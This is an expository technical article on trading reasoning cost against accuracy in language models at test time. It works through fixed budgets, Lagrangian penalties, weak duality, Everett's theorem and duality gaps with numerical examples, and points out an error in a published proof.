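# Test-time compute as a trade-off between reasoning cost and accuracy: fixed budgets and Lagrangian penalties

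## What does a model trade when it reasons for longer?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. A trained model can often answer more accurately if it computes for longer, but the extra hardware time costs money and the answer takes longer to arrive. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this practice test-time scaling and describe it as spending more computation on search, verification or tools when the model is used, typically without changing the model permanently.

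An operator can decide how much compute to use in two ways. With a fixed budget, the operator maximises accuracy while keeping cost to at most B. With a penalty, the operator maximises accuracy minus λ times cost, where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost, measured in accuracy. If the unit is a thousand tokens and λ is 0.01, another thousand tokens is worth using only where it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimisation technique, turns the budget problem into the penalty problem by replacing the limit on a resource with a penalty for using it. The two problems are closely related but do not always have the same solution.

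### Longer traces and more samples

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, and each takes one pass through the model. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far, regardless of how difficult or important the token is. A model that writes only its answer can therefore do little computation to reach it. Generating a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the answer, lets the model do more computation because each intermediate result becomes input for the steps that follow.

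Sequential reasoning lengthens a single trace. The model may work through more steps, check them, go back and try another route. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes Self-Refine among sequential methods. In Self-Refine, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it.

Parallel reasoning produces several traces for the same question. The traces can end in different answers because the software draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. Best-of-N uses a second model to score the N candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. Hybrid methods such as tree search branch into several partial traces, score them, and extend only the promising ones.

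The same randomness makes accuracy a probability. A model's accuracy on one question is the share of its answers that would be correct if it answered the question many times under the same settings. Its accuracy on a set of questions is the average of these probabilities, and a benchmark score is an estimate of that average.

Taking a majority vote over several samples can raise accuracy, but each added sample helps less. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. One sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of three 64.8%, a vote of five 68.3% and a vote of seven 71.0%. Each further pair of samples takes the same compute but adds less accuracy: 4.8 percentage points, then 3.5, then 2.8. Nearly all measurements of test-time compute show diminishing returns like these. Voting selects the answer the model gives most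 often, and on some questions that answer is wrong, so more samples make the result worse. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, a vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time and a vote of seven 29.0%.

On real questions, large gains in accuracy can require far more compute. Wang and colleagues cite a result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model's accuracy was 69.7% with a single sample and 80% with a majority vote over 64 samples. The examination has thirty problems, so using 64 times as many samples yielded about three more correct answers.

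### Measures of cost

Most research on reasoning length measures resource use in tokens, which are the easiest unit to count. Token counts do not compare well between models, since a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than a token from a small one. Counting samples is coarser still, because one trace may be ten times as long as another. Counting arithmetic operations puts different models on one scale, but customers see only the bill and the delay.

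Counting only the tokens a model writes understates its cost, because providers charge separately for the tokens it reads, and a model that works through a long task with tools rereads its own history at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by an independent testing firm, reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens over the firm's set of tests and wrote 275 million, less than 1% as many. At list prices, the output costs about $11,000. The input would add about $4,500 even if every token qualified for the 98% discount on text the provider has already processed.

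When samples run in parallel, the total number of tokens is the sum of their lengths, but the delay depends on the longest one. For example, 64 samples of 9,000 tokens each total 576,000 tokens. On hardware that generates 50 tokens a second for each sample, they would take over three hours one after another but only three minutes in parallel. If one of them ran to 18,000 tokens instead, it would double the wait for the vote but add under 2% to the total tokens. The tokens within a single trace can't be generated in parallel this way, because each depends on the one before.

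Users can also pay more to get the same number of tokens faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token.

*Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey that audited 15 systems and families of methods, concluded that many headline savings are not directly comparable because researchers differ in how they count rejected samples, calls to a scoring model and time spent queueing. For example, an experimenter who draws eight samples but reports the length of only the one returned leaves out most of the computation.

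### The accuracy-cost frontier

Each available way of answering is a point on a graph of accuracy against cost. A point is not worth choosing if another is at least as accurate and costs less. The remaining points form the accuracy-cost frontier, which testers usually call the Pareto frontier. It shows the highest accuracy attainable at each level of cost. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains the term as meaning that "for a given level of intelligence, there is no cheaper model".

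Many current models have an effort setting that lets the user request more or less reasoning. Developers train the model to respond to this setting, but it doesn't impose a hard limit. Running one model at each setting gives a curve of accuracy against reasoning cost. The table shows measurements from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The score is a composite index of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so it is a proxy for accuracy, not the probability of a correct answer.

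| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens, all tests (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 96.5 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200.4 |

Moving from low to medium adds nine points for 7.9 million more tokens, which is more than one point per million. From medium to high, the gain falls to about 0.4 points per million. The next 6.7 million tokens add no visible gain, although the published scores are whole numbers, so rounding could hide a gain of nearly a point. The last step adds two points for 22 million tokens, less than a tenth of a point per million, and doubles the time per task. Whether to take that step depends on how much the user values a point.

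Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same flattening over a wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that moving from the lowest setting to the highest increased the model's output elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and raised its score from 58 to 66 on an earlier version of the index. Gaining the last of those eight points raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis listed xhigh as the model's top setting for intelligence, with a score of 50.

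For a buyer who can choose among several models, the frontier consists of the best points from all their curves. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. The frontier also depends on how cost is measured. Every effort setting of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was on the frontier when Artificial Analysis measured cost in dollars, but only the low and medium settings were when it measured cost in output tokens. By November, when Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's models filled most of both frontiers. Anthropic and Meta also had models on the dollar frontier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model on the token frontier.

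Higher effort does not always mean higher cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of interactive environments where a model must take many actions to finish a task. With a standard set-up that let the model carry its own notes forward, the run with no reasoning effort scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. The run at maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, the highest score and lowest cost of all six settings. Better reasoning at each step probably saved many steps. Effort is therefore a poor proxy for cost, and a cost-accuracy frontier has to be based on measured usage over the whole task.

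### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that adds nothing or does harm. Where the accuracy curve is flat, the model already has its answer and keeps checking it, so cutting the trace there saves money without changing accuracy. Elsewhere, the extra reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as the vote did above when each sample was right only 40% of the time, and cutting it would also improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction can hurt on simpler problems, and some experiments find that accuracy peaks at a certain trace length and then falls.

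The opposite fault is underthinking, in which a model stops reasoning too early on a hard question. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the waste in deployed systems to applying the same heavy reasoning to every question, whatever its difficulty. An average curve, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, can't show how extra tokens affect individual questions. A flat stretch may mean that the extra tokens helped on no question, or that they helped on some and hurt on others.

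### Three kinds of budget

"A budget of 4,000 tokens" can mean several things, and research papers often don't distinguish them. It may be a limit on each reasoning trace. It may be an average over many questions, so one trace can use 7,000 tokens if others use fewer than 4,000 to compensate. Or it may be a total shared by a particular group of questions, such as 8,000 tokens for two, which the system can divide as it likes but cannot exceed.

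The difference is in accuracy. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets them right 95% of the time with 1,000 tokens and does no better with more. The other half are hard, and the model gets them right 20% of the time with fewer than 7,000 tokens and 60% of the time with 7,000 or more. Suppose also that the system can tell easy questions from hard ones.

- With a cap of 4,000 on each answer, no hard question ever gets enough, and accuracy is 57.5%.
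- With an average of 4,000, the system spends 1,000 on each easy question and 7,000 on each hard one, and accuracy is 77.5%.
- With a pool of 8,000 for every two questions, drawn at random, the result is 72.5%. One pair in four consists of two hard questions, and the pool covers only one of them. Another pair in four consists of two easy questions and leaves 6,000 tokens that no later pair can use.

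As a pool covers more questions, such bad draws matter less and the pool behaves more like an average. The right kind of budget depends on what it is meant to limit. A cap suits delay, because each user waits for their own answer and doesn't benefit when someone else's is short. An average suits a monthly bill, and a pool suits a batch of work with a fixed allowance.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

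The example took for granted a rule that gives 1,000 tokens to one question and 7,000 to another. Such a rule is a policy: it maps a question to an amount or a course of reasoning, possibly with some randomness. "Draw eight samples and take the majority vote" is a policy that ignores the question; "keep sampling until three answers in a row agree" is one that responds to it. Write A(π) for the average accuracy of a policy π and C(π) for its average cost. Under an average budget, the height of the frontier at B is then

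F(B) = the largest A(π) among all policies with C(π) ≤ B.

When a developer trains a model to control its own reasoning, the model is the policy, since its parameters determine how long the trace tends to be. Developers usually use reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to training questions, a reward function scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely.

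For mathematics and programming, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A correct response of 500 tokens then receives the same reward as a correct response of 20,000, so training does not penalize the extra compute. Wang and colleagues name this kind of sparse reward as a cause of overthinking, because it discourages risk and the model learns to verify its work excessively, even on simple tasks.

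## Why is a compute penalty the Lagrangian relaxation of a compute budget?

Surveys of efficient reasoning present the budget and the penalty as two versions of one problem. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes two definitions from an earlier survey of test-time compute. Both concern a single question x and the reasoning r used to answer it, which may be one trace or a set of samples. P(r, x) measures performance, and E(r, x) measures efficiency.

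- L1, or controllable test-time compute: maximise P(r, x) subject to E(r, x) ≥ 1/C, where C is the budget.
- L2, or adaptive test-time compute: maximise P(r, x) + αE(r, x), where α is the efficiency weight.

L1 and L2 are only labels here, unrelated to the L1 and L2 norms or to L1, the language model trained to keep to a requested length. If efficiency is the inverse of cost, as in Wu and colleagues' example, the condition E ≥ 1/C means that the cost of answering the question must be at most C.

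Wu and colleagues call the two views "equivalent" and describe L2 as the Lagrangian relaxation of L1. The relation is easiest to derive for an average budget, using cost instead of efficiency.

### From a limit to a price

Fisher (1985) explains in *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation* that the method suits problems that would be easy to solve without a few awkward constraints. A compute budget is such a constraint because tokens spent on one question are not available for the others.

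As before, A(π) is the average accuracy of a policy π and C(π) is its average cost. The budget problem is to maximise A(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B. Its Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = A(π) + λ(B − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

B − C(π) is the unspent part of the budget. The Lagrangian gives a policy credit for unspent compute, at λ per unit, and charges it for overspending at the same rate. The relaxed problem drops the limit altogether and maximises L over all policies, including those that overspend. Multiplying out the bracket gives

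L(π, λ) = A(π) − λC(π) + λB.

The last term, λB, is the same for every policy. With a budget of 2,000 tokens per question and λ at 0.05 per thousand tokens, it adds 0.10 to every policy's score, so it does not change which policy scores highest. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian therefore also maximises the penalised objective, A(π) − λC(π), and an operator can solve the penalised problem without knowing the budget. The λB term is still needed to calculate an upper bound on the accuracy of any policy within the budget.

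Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier or a dual variable, and economists call it a shadow price. Here it is the price of compute.

### One problem for each question

An average over questions is a sum divided by their number, so the penalised objective can be split up. Write a_q(b) for the accuracy on question q when the system gives it an amount of reasoning b, and c(b) for the cost of that amount. For N questions,

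A(π) − λC(π) = (1/N) × the sum over all questions of [a_q(b_q) − λc(b_q)].

Each bracket depends only on the amount for one question, and no limit connects the brackets any more, so the sum is largest when each bracket is as large as possible. For each question, the system chooses the amount b that maximises the net value, a_q(b) − λc(b).

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to decide how many answers to sample before a majority vote. Each set has 200 questions, and each question can get 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples, so there are 5²⁰⁰ possible allocations, a 140-digit number. For a given compute penalty, solving the relaxed problem requires only five net values per question, or 1,000 in total.

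The split depends on being able to set the amount of compute for each question independently. With a trained model this isn't possible, because a change in its parameters can lengthen or shorten its traces on every question at once. The λB term still drops out and the penalised objective is still an average over questions, but the best available model may not use the best amount of compute for each question.

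This example applies the rule to three questions. The system can spend 1, 2, 4 or 8 thousand tokens on each. The net values in the table use λ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, so the four penalties are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

| | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A, net value | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
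| B, accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B, net value | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C, accuracy | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C, net value | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

The best choice is 1,000 tokens for A, 4,000 for B and 1,000 for C. Question A is almost solved at 1,000 tokens, so another thousand would add only four percentage points of accuracy, less than the five-point penalty. On question B, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens adds twenty points for a penalty of ten, but going on to 8,000 adds only ten for a penalty of twenty. Question C gains too little from more tokens to offset the penalty. This allocation uses 6,000 tokens, and the accuracies sum to 1.75, which is the expected number of correct answers out of three. Splitting the same 6,000 tokens equally gives 0.94 + 0.60 + 0.06 = 1.60.

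If the penalty coefficient falls to 0.02, the best choice is 2,000 tokens for A, 8,000 for B and still 1,000 for C. Total token use rises to 11,000 and summed accuracy to 1.89. Using averages instead of sums would divide both accuracy and tokens by three without changing the choices or the coefficients.

### An upper bound from any price

The relaxed problem also limits what any policy within the budget can achieve. Take a policy π that keeps to the budget. Its unspent budget, B − C(π), is zero or positive, so

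A(π) ≤ A(π) + λ(B − C(π)).

The right-hand side is the Lagrangian of π, which cannot exceed the largest Lagrangian over all policies. Call that largest value G(λ). Every policy within the budget then has an accuracy of at most G(λ), and so does the best of them. With F(B) again standing for the height of the accuracy-cost frontier at B,

F(B) ≤ G(λ) for every λ ≥ 0.

This result is weak duality. The proof works for accuracy curves of any shape, including ones that jump, flatten or fall. Boyd and Vandenberghe also note in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality holds for non-convex problems. The proof requires λ ≥ 0, because a negative λ would penalize unspent compute instead of rewarding it.

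In the example with a budget of 6,000 tokens, a penalty of λ = 0.02 per thousand tokens gives a bound of 1.79, because the best net values sum to 1.67 and λB adds 0.12. A penalty of 0.15 gives 1.85. A penalty of 0.05 gives 1.45 + 0.30 = 1.75, and the allocation chosen at that penalty achieves this score, so no allocation of 6,000 tokens can do better. Someone who has tried only the equal split, which scores 1.60, can use this bound to see that a better allocation would add at most 0.15.

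The lowest bound can be higher than any value achievable within the budget. Fisher gives a small example with four yes-or-no choices that share a budget of ten units of a resource. With no penalty, the selected items need twelve units, and with a penalty of 6 per unit, no item is worth selecting. A penalty of 1 per unit gives the lowest bound, 18, but the best selection that fits the budget is worth 16. The difference of 2 is the duality gap, and when such a gap exists, a budget and a penalty can give different answers.

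### Everett's theorem

Weak duality starts from a budget, whereas *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) starts from a penalty weight λ ≥ 0. Its theorem applies unchanged when the resource is tokens. If a policy π* maximises the penalised objective for some λ, then no policy that uses the same amount of compute or less is more accurate. π* therefore also solves the budget problem whose budget equals the compute π* uses.

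The proof takes two lines. Because π* is best at price λ, every other policy π satisfies

A(π*) − λC(π*) ≥ A(π) − λC(π).

Moving the cost of π* to the other side gives

A(π*) ≥ A(π) + λ(C(π*) − C(π)).

If π costs no more than π*, the last term is zero or positive, and A(π*) ≥ A(π).

Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate the theorem for arbitrary real-valued functions on an arbitrary set. This generality suits language models because samples come in whole numbers, accuracy can drop when a model reasons for too long, and there is no known formula for accuracy as a function of compute. A calculus-based argument would need smooth curves, but Everett's only compares policies. Everett's abstract calls the method "fail-safe" because it may not find a solution, but any solution it does find is a true one.

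In the three-question example, the theorem shows that 1.89 is the highest summed accuracy for 11,000 tokens, so there is no need to check the other 63 allocations. It also qualifies a claim in the survey that introduced the labels L1 and L2. The survey describes L2 methods as more practical because they need no budget set in advance, but every weight implies a budget, which the operator learns only after running the system.

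The theorem does not guarantee that every budget has a matching Lagrange multiplier. Brooks and Geoffrion warn that, for many problems of practical interest, no multiplier makes resource use exactly equal a given limit.

### Why spending never rises with the price

Suppose π₁ is the best policy at a price λ₁ and π₂ is the best at a lower price λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own price:

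A(π₁) − λ₁C(π₁) ≥ A(π₂) − λ₁C(π₂)

A(π₂) − λ₂C(π₂) ≥ A(π₁) − λ₂C(π₁)

When the two inequalities are added, the accuracies cancel and leave

(λ₁ − λ₂)(C(π₂) − C(π₁)) ≥ 0.

Since λ₁ > λ₂, C(π₂) must be at least C(π₁), so raising the penalty per unit of compute cannot increase compute use. By the second inequality, it cannot increase accuracy either.

Zhai and colleagues prove the same result for each question separately. More reasoning is preferred to less only while λ is below the extra accuracy divided by the extra compute. If λ is measured per thousand tokens, the second thousand tokens on question A adds 0.04 to accuracy, so the system uses them only when λ is below 0.04. On question B, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens adds 0.10, so the threshold is 0.10/4 = 0.025. Calculating every threshold gives the full list of the system's choices as λ varies.

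| Price per thousand tokens | Thousands of tokens for A, B and C | Total cost (thousands) | Summed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 1.55 |
| 0.04 to 0.10 | 1, 4, 1 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 to 0.04 | 2, 4, 1 | 7 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 to 0.025 | 2, 8, 1 | 11 | 1.89 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 2, 8, 4 | 14 | 1.92 |
| Below 0.005 | 4, 8, 8 | 20 | 1.95 |

At a price on the boundary between two rows, the choices in both rows are equally good.

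Because token use never rises as the penalty increases, an operator can find the penalty that meets a given budget by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the budget is 11,000 tokens and the penalty lies between 0 and 0.06. The midpoint, 0.03, leads to a use of only 7,000 tokens, so the right penalty must be lower. The midpoint of the remaining range, 0.015, leads to exactly 11,000. Zhai and colleagues find their penalties this way. *ZEBRA* (2026) applies the same search to a budget that several phases of a multi-agent system share.

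### The price as the slope of the frontier

Suppose the best policy at price λ spends exactly B. By Everett's theorem its accuracy is F(B). Weak duality applies to any other budget B′ as well, and at the same price it gives

F(B′) ≤ F(B) + λ(B′ − B).

On a graph of accuracy against cost, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that passes through the frontier at B. By the inequality, the frontier never rises above this line. If the frontier is smooth at B, the line is tangent to it there, so λ is the frontier's slope at B. A slightly larger budget then raises accuracy by about λ per unit of budget added. Economists call this rate a shadow price, as *Mathematical methods for economic theory* explains.

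A frontier has no single slope at a corner, so a range of penalties leads to the same point. In the example, going from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens adds 0.10 per thousand, and the next thousand adds 0.04. Any penalty between 0.04 and 0.10 per thousand tokens therefore leads to using 6,000 tokens, as in the table.

Measurements on DeepSeek-V3 fit this account. Zhai and colleagues sampled 48 answers from the model to each of 200 competition mathematics questions, estimated the accuracy of a majority vote at each sample count, and searched for the penalty per sample that matched each of three average budgets.

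| Target budget (samples per question) | Price found | Samples used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.057 | 1.51 | 55.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.021 | 1.95 | 57.1% |
| 3.0 | 0.008 | 3.02 | 58.6% |

Another sample is worth drawing only if it adds at least 5.7 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer at the tightest budget, or 0.8 points at the loosest. Between the first two rows, accuracy rises by 1.6 points for 0.44 more samples, or about 3.6 points per sample. Between the last two, the rate is about 1.4 points per sample. Each rate falls between the per-sample penalties for the two rows it compares, as the two inequalities in the monotonicity proof require. These accuracies assume that the allocation is chosen with full knowledge of how every question responds to more samples, which no deployed system has.

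Where the budget is larger than the system can use, the frontier is flat, so the multiplier is zero. In the three-question example, no allocation scores more than 1.95, and 20,000 tokens are enough to reach that score. An operator with 25,000 tokens would therefore gain nothing from more. Brooks and Geoffrion adjust Everett's condition to cover this case. To solve the budget problem, the penalised optimum must use exactly the budget if the multiplier is positive, but only has to stay within it if the multiplier is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe call the corresponding rule complementary slackness, under which a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

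Zhai and colleagues observed this case on GSM8K, grade-school word problems that DeepSeek-V3 answers correctly 94.6% of the time with one sample. The multiplier was 0.021 with an average budget of 1.5 samples. It was zero with budgets of 2 and 3 samples, and the best allocation used 1.765 samples per question both times. On most of these questions, extra samples did not improve the vote even without a penalty.

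### Which budget a single price relaxes

The derivation used one limit on average compute, which produced one multiplier for all questions. Capping the compute for each answer instead gives N constraints for N questions. A Lagrangian has one multiplier for each constraint, as Boyd and Vandenberghe explain, so each question gets its own multiplier, λ_q, which measures how much accuracy on that question would improve with a looser cap.

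In general, a single penalty weight shared by all questions cannot replace a separate cap on each question. Suppose questions A, B and C are each capped at 2,000 tokens, and the model uses the full 2,000 on each. The penalised optimum for A is 2,000 tokens only if the weight is between 0.005 and 0.04, while B requires a weight between 0.10 and 0.20. C requires a weight of exactly 0.01, at which 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are equally good. A weight that limits B to 2,000 tokens would reduce A to 1,000.

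Equal caps waste compute because the marginal gains differ. Taking a thousand tokens from A loses 0.04 and taking a thousand from C loses 0.01, but giving both thousands to B gains 0.20. The net gain of 0.15 is the difference between the equal split and the best allocation of 6,000 tokens.

Researchers sometimes deliberately set different penalties for different questions. In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with one λ for all questions, then replace it with a separate λ_q, lower for harder questions, to encourage longer reasoning on them. Their explanation assumes that harder questions gain at least as much from extra compute as easier ones, although they note that their training algorithm doesn't need the assumption. Question C is a counterexample because it is harder than question B but gains less from every increase in tokens. A single λ already allocates more compute to hard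 questions that benefit from it, such as B. If the aim is the highest average accuracy within an average budget, a lower λ for C would use tokens that could raise accuracy more on other questions.

Questions that share a token budget also share one penalty per token. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, set a total token budget for a batch and apply the same penalty, the "global shadow price", to every question in it. For a fixed batch, this is the same as an average budget, since the total is the average multiplied by the number of questions. A new batch generally needs a new penalty. In the earlier example of 8,000 tokens for every two questions, a pair of easy questions leaves 6,000 tokens unused, so its penalty is zero. A pair of hard questions has enough for only one to get the 7,000 tokens it needs. Those tokens raise accuracy by 0.40, or about 0.057 per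 thousand, so the penalty must be at least that high. At any lower penalty, the penalised optimum would spend 7,000 tokens on each question and exceed the budget.

L1 sets a separate limit for each question. For any one question, L2 is the Lagrangian relaxation of L1, with a weight α suited to that question. A system would normally use the same α for every question, in which case it relaxes a limit on average efficiency rather than the separate limits in L1.

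Average efficiency also differs from average cost. If efficiency is the inverse of cost, two answers of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens have the same average efficiency as two answers of 1,800 tokens each, even though their average cost is 5,000 tokens. A short answer can therefore mask a very long one. With cost c, the term α/c also penalizes each extra token by about α/c², so the penalty per extra token is one-sixteenth as large at 8,000 tokens as at 2,000. A penalty of λ times cost is the same for every token. When Wu and colleagues later define adaptive reasoning formally, they use performance minus λ times cost, averaged over questions, which is the relaxation of an average compute budget.

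## When do a budget and a penalty give different answers?

Everett's theorem gives every penalty on compute a matching budget, but some budgets have no matching penalty, so Wu and colleagues go too far in calling the two forms equivalent. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026), which trains a controller to decide how many more answers to sample, makes a narrower, correct claim that optimising with fixed penalties on samples and on sampling rounds is equivalent to optimising the Lagrangian relaxation of a problem with two budgets. However, the best policy for the relaxation is not always the best policy within the budgets. Whether the two match depends largely on whether the operator can randomise and how the penalty measures reasoning cost.

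### Allocations that no price selects

Suppose the three questions A, B and C from the earlier example share 8,000 tokens. The best allocation is 2,000 for A, 4,000 for B and 2,000 for C, with a summed accuracy of 0.94 + 0.80 + 0.06 = 1.80. No value of λ produces this allocation, because B gets 4,000 tokens only if λ is between 0.025 and 0.10 per thousand tokens, and C gets 2,000 only if λ is exactly 0.01. At that value, B would get 8,000.

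Token use jumps when the penalty rate crosses 0.025. Just above that rate the system uses 7,000 tokens and scores 1.79, and just below it the system uses 11,000, which exceeds the budget. Any rate that keeps the system within budget leaves at least 1,000 tokens unused, although giving them to C would add another 0.01 of accuracy.

The lowest upper bound that any price gives, known as the dual bound, comes from λ = 0.025. The best net values there sum to 1.615 and λB adds 0.20, which makes 1.815. The duality gap is therefore 0.015. Other budgets have larger gaps or none:

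| Total budget (thousands of tokens) | Best summed accuracy | Dual bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 1.815 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.865 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |

A graph of accuracy against tokens used shows why. Choosing the best allocation at penalty λ is equivalent to lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches a point. A segment of slope 0.025 joins the allocations that use 7,000 and 11,000 tokens, and the best allocation for 8,000 lies just below it. Any lowered line touches at least one end of the segment before it reaches that allocation. A penalty can therefore select only points on the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that passes on or above every point. The dual bound is the height of this envelope at the budget.

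Such hidden points are common when someone trades off two criteria with a weighted sum. Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, studied points scattered uniformly at random in a square. As the number of points grows, weighted sums find on average only between 1/2 and 5/6 of the points that no other point beats on both criteria. In their experiments the share was close to 0.7. A reasoning system's options are not scattered at random, so these fractions don't predict how many allocations a penalty will miss.

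Majority voting produces hidden points because a second sample does not improve accuracy unless a third follows. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and the system breaks ties at random. With two samples, both are right with probability p². Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the tie-break then picks it half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as for one sample. Since two samples cost more than one, exactly two is never the best choice at a positive price. Measurements by Zhai and colleagues fit this. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8% with one sample per question and 51.7% with two. Across three models, their priced allocation gave two samples to 3–10% of the questions and four samples to 7–17%. The few assignments of two are probably noise, since each accuracy estimate came from only 48 answers.

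### Randomising between two allocations

The gap closes if the system may randomise between allocations and the budget limits only average spending. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the system can use the 7,000-token allocation with probability 3/4 and the 11,000-token allocation with probability 1/4. Average spending is then 0.75 × 7,000 + 0.25 × 11,000 = 8,000 tokens, and average accuracy is 0.75 × 1.79 + 0.25 × 1.89 = 1.815, which equals the dual bound.

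The same construction works for any two policies. If π₁ uses compute C₁ and has accuracy A₁, and π₂ uses compute C₂ and has accuracy A₂, then choosing between them with a suitably biased coin can reach any point on the segment joining (C₁, A₁) and (C₂, A₂). The frontier over all randomised policies therefore coincides with the concave envelope, so the budget and the penalty reach the same value.

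However, a quarter of the time the system spends 11,000 tokens. An operator who pays a monthly bill can accept that, but one with a hard limit of 8,000 tokens for these three questions cannot, so their best score is still 1.80. Randomising also means that question B sometimes gets 4,000 tokens and sometimes 8,000, for reasons unrelated to the question.

### An error in a published proof

Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim, in their Proposition 1, that the duality gap is zero even when every question gets one definite amount of compute, with no randomising. If that were true, the allocation they find by bisection would solve the budget problem exactly. The 8,000-token example, which has only one question, contradicts the proposition.

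Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3 using 1 unit of compute and 0.9 using 16 units, and the budget B is 8.5 units. Without randomising, only the 1-unit option fits the budget, so the best accuracy is 0.3. The two options have equal net value (accuracy minus λ times compute) at λ = 0.6/15 = 0.04, where both equal 0.26. Adding λB = 0.34 gives a dual bound of 0.6, which is 0.3 above the best accuracy without randomising. Every other λ gives a higher bound. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin uses 8.5 units on average and reaches an accuracy of 0.6.

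The proof replaces each definite choice with a set of probabilities over the possible amounts, which turns the problem into a linear programme. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner of the region of allowed solutions. The mistake is in the next step, where the proof is meant to show that every corner is unmixed, meaning that each question gets one amount with probability 1. The argument is that if a question were mixed, one could shift a little probability between two amounts in either direction. The mixed solution would then lie midway between two allowed solutions and could not be a corner.

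This step leaves out the budget. When the two amounts differ in cost and the budget is fully spent, one of the two shifts exceeds it. In the example, the fair coin uses the full budget of 8.5, so any shift towards the expensive option goes over. The fair coin is therefore a corner, even though it is mixed. The rest of the proof is sound and shows that the gap is zero for randomised allocations.

The paper's own search procedure relies on randomising because average compute falls in steps as the penalty rises. It takes two neighbouring penalty values, one that uses more compute than the target and one that uses less, and randomly mixes their assignments until expected compute equals the target. Without mixing, the search can miss the target noticeably. For Qwen2.5-7B and a target of 3 samples per question, it reached 2.835.

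A second proof, about the classifier that predicts each question's allocation in deployment, also has a faulty last step. Let ε be the probability that the classifier departs from the penalized optimum, M the largest net value it can lose on one question, and C the average compute it uses. According to the theorem, its accuracy is at most Mε below the best possible. The derivation gives a bound of Mε + λ(B − C) and then drops the second term, which is valid only if the classifier uses at least the budget B. In the tests with DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics, it used less, averaging 1.45, 1.87 and 2.73 samples against budgets of 1.5, 2 and 3.

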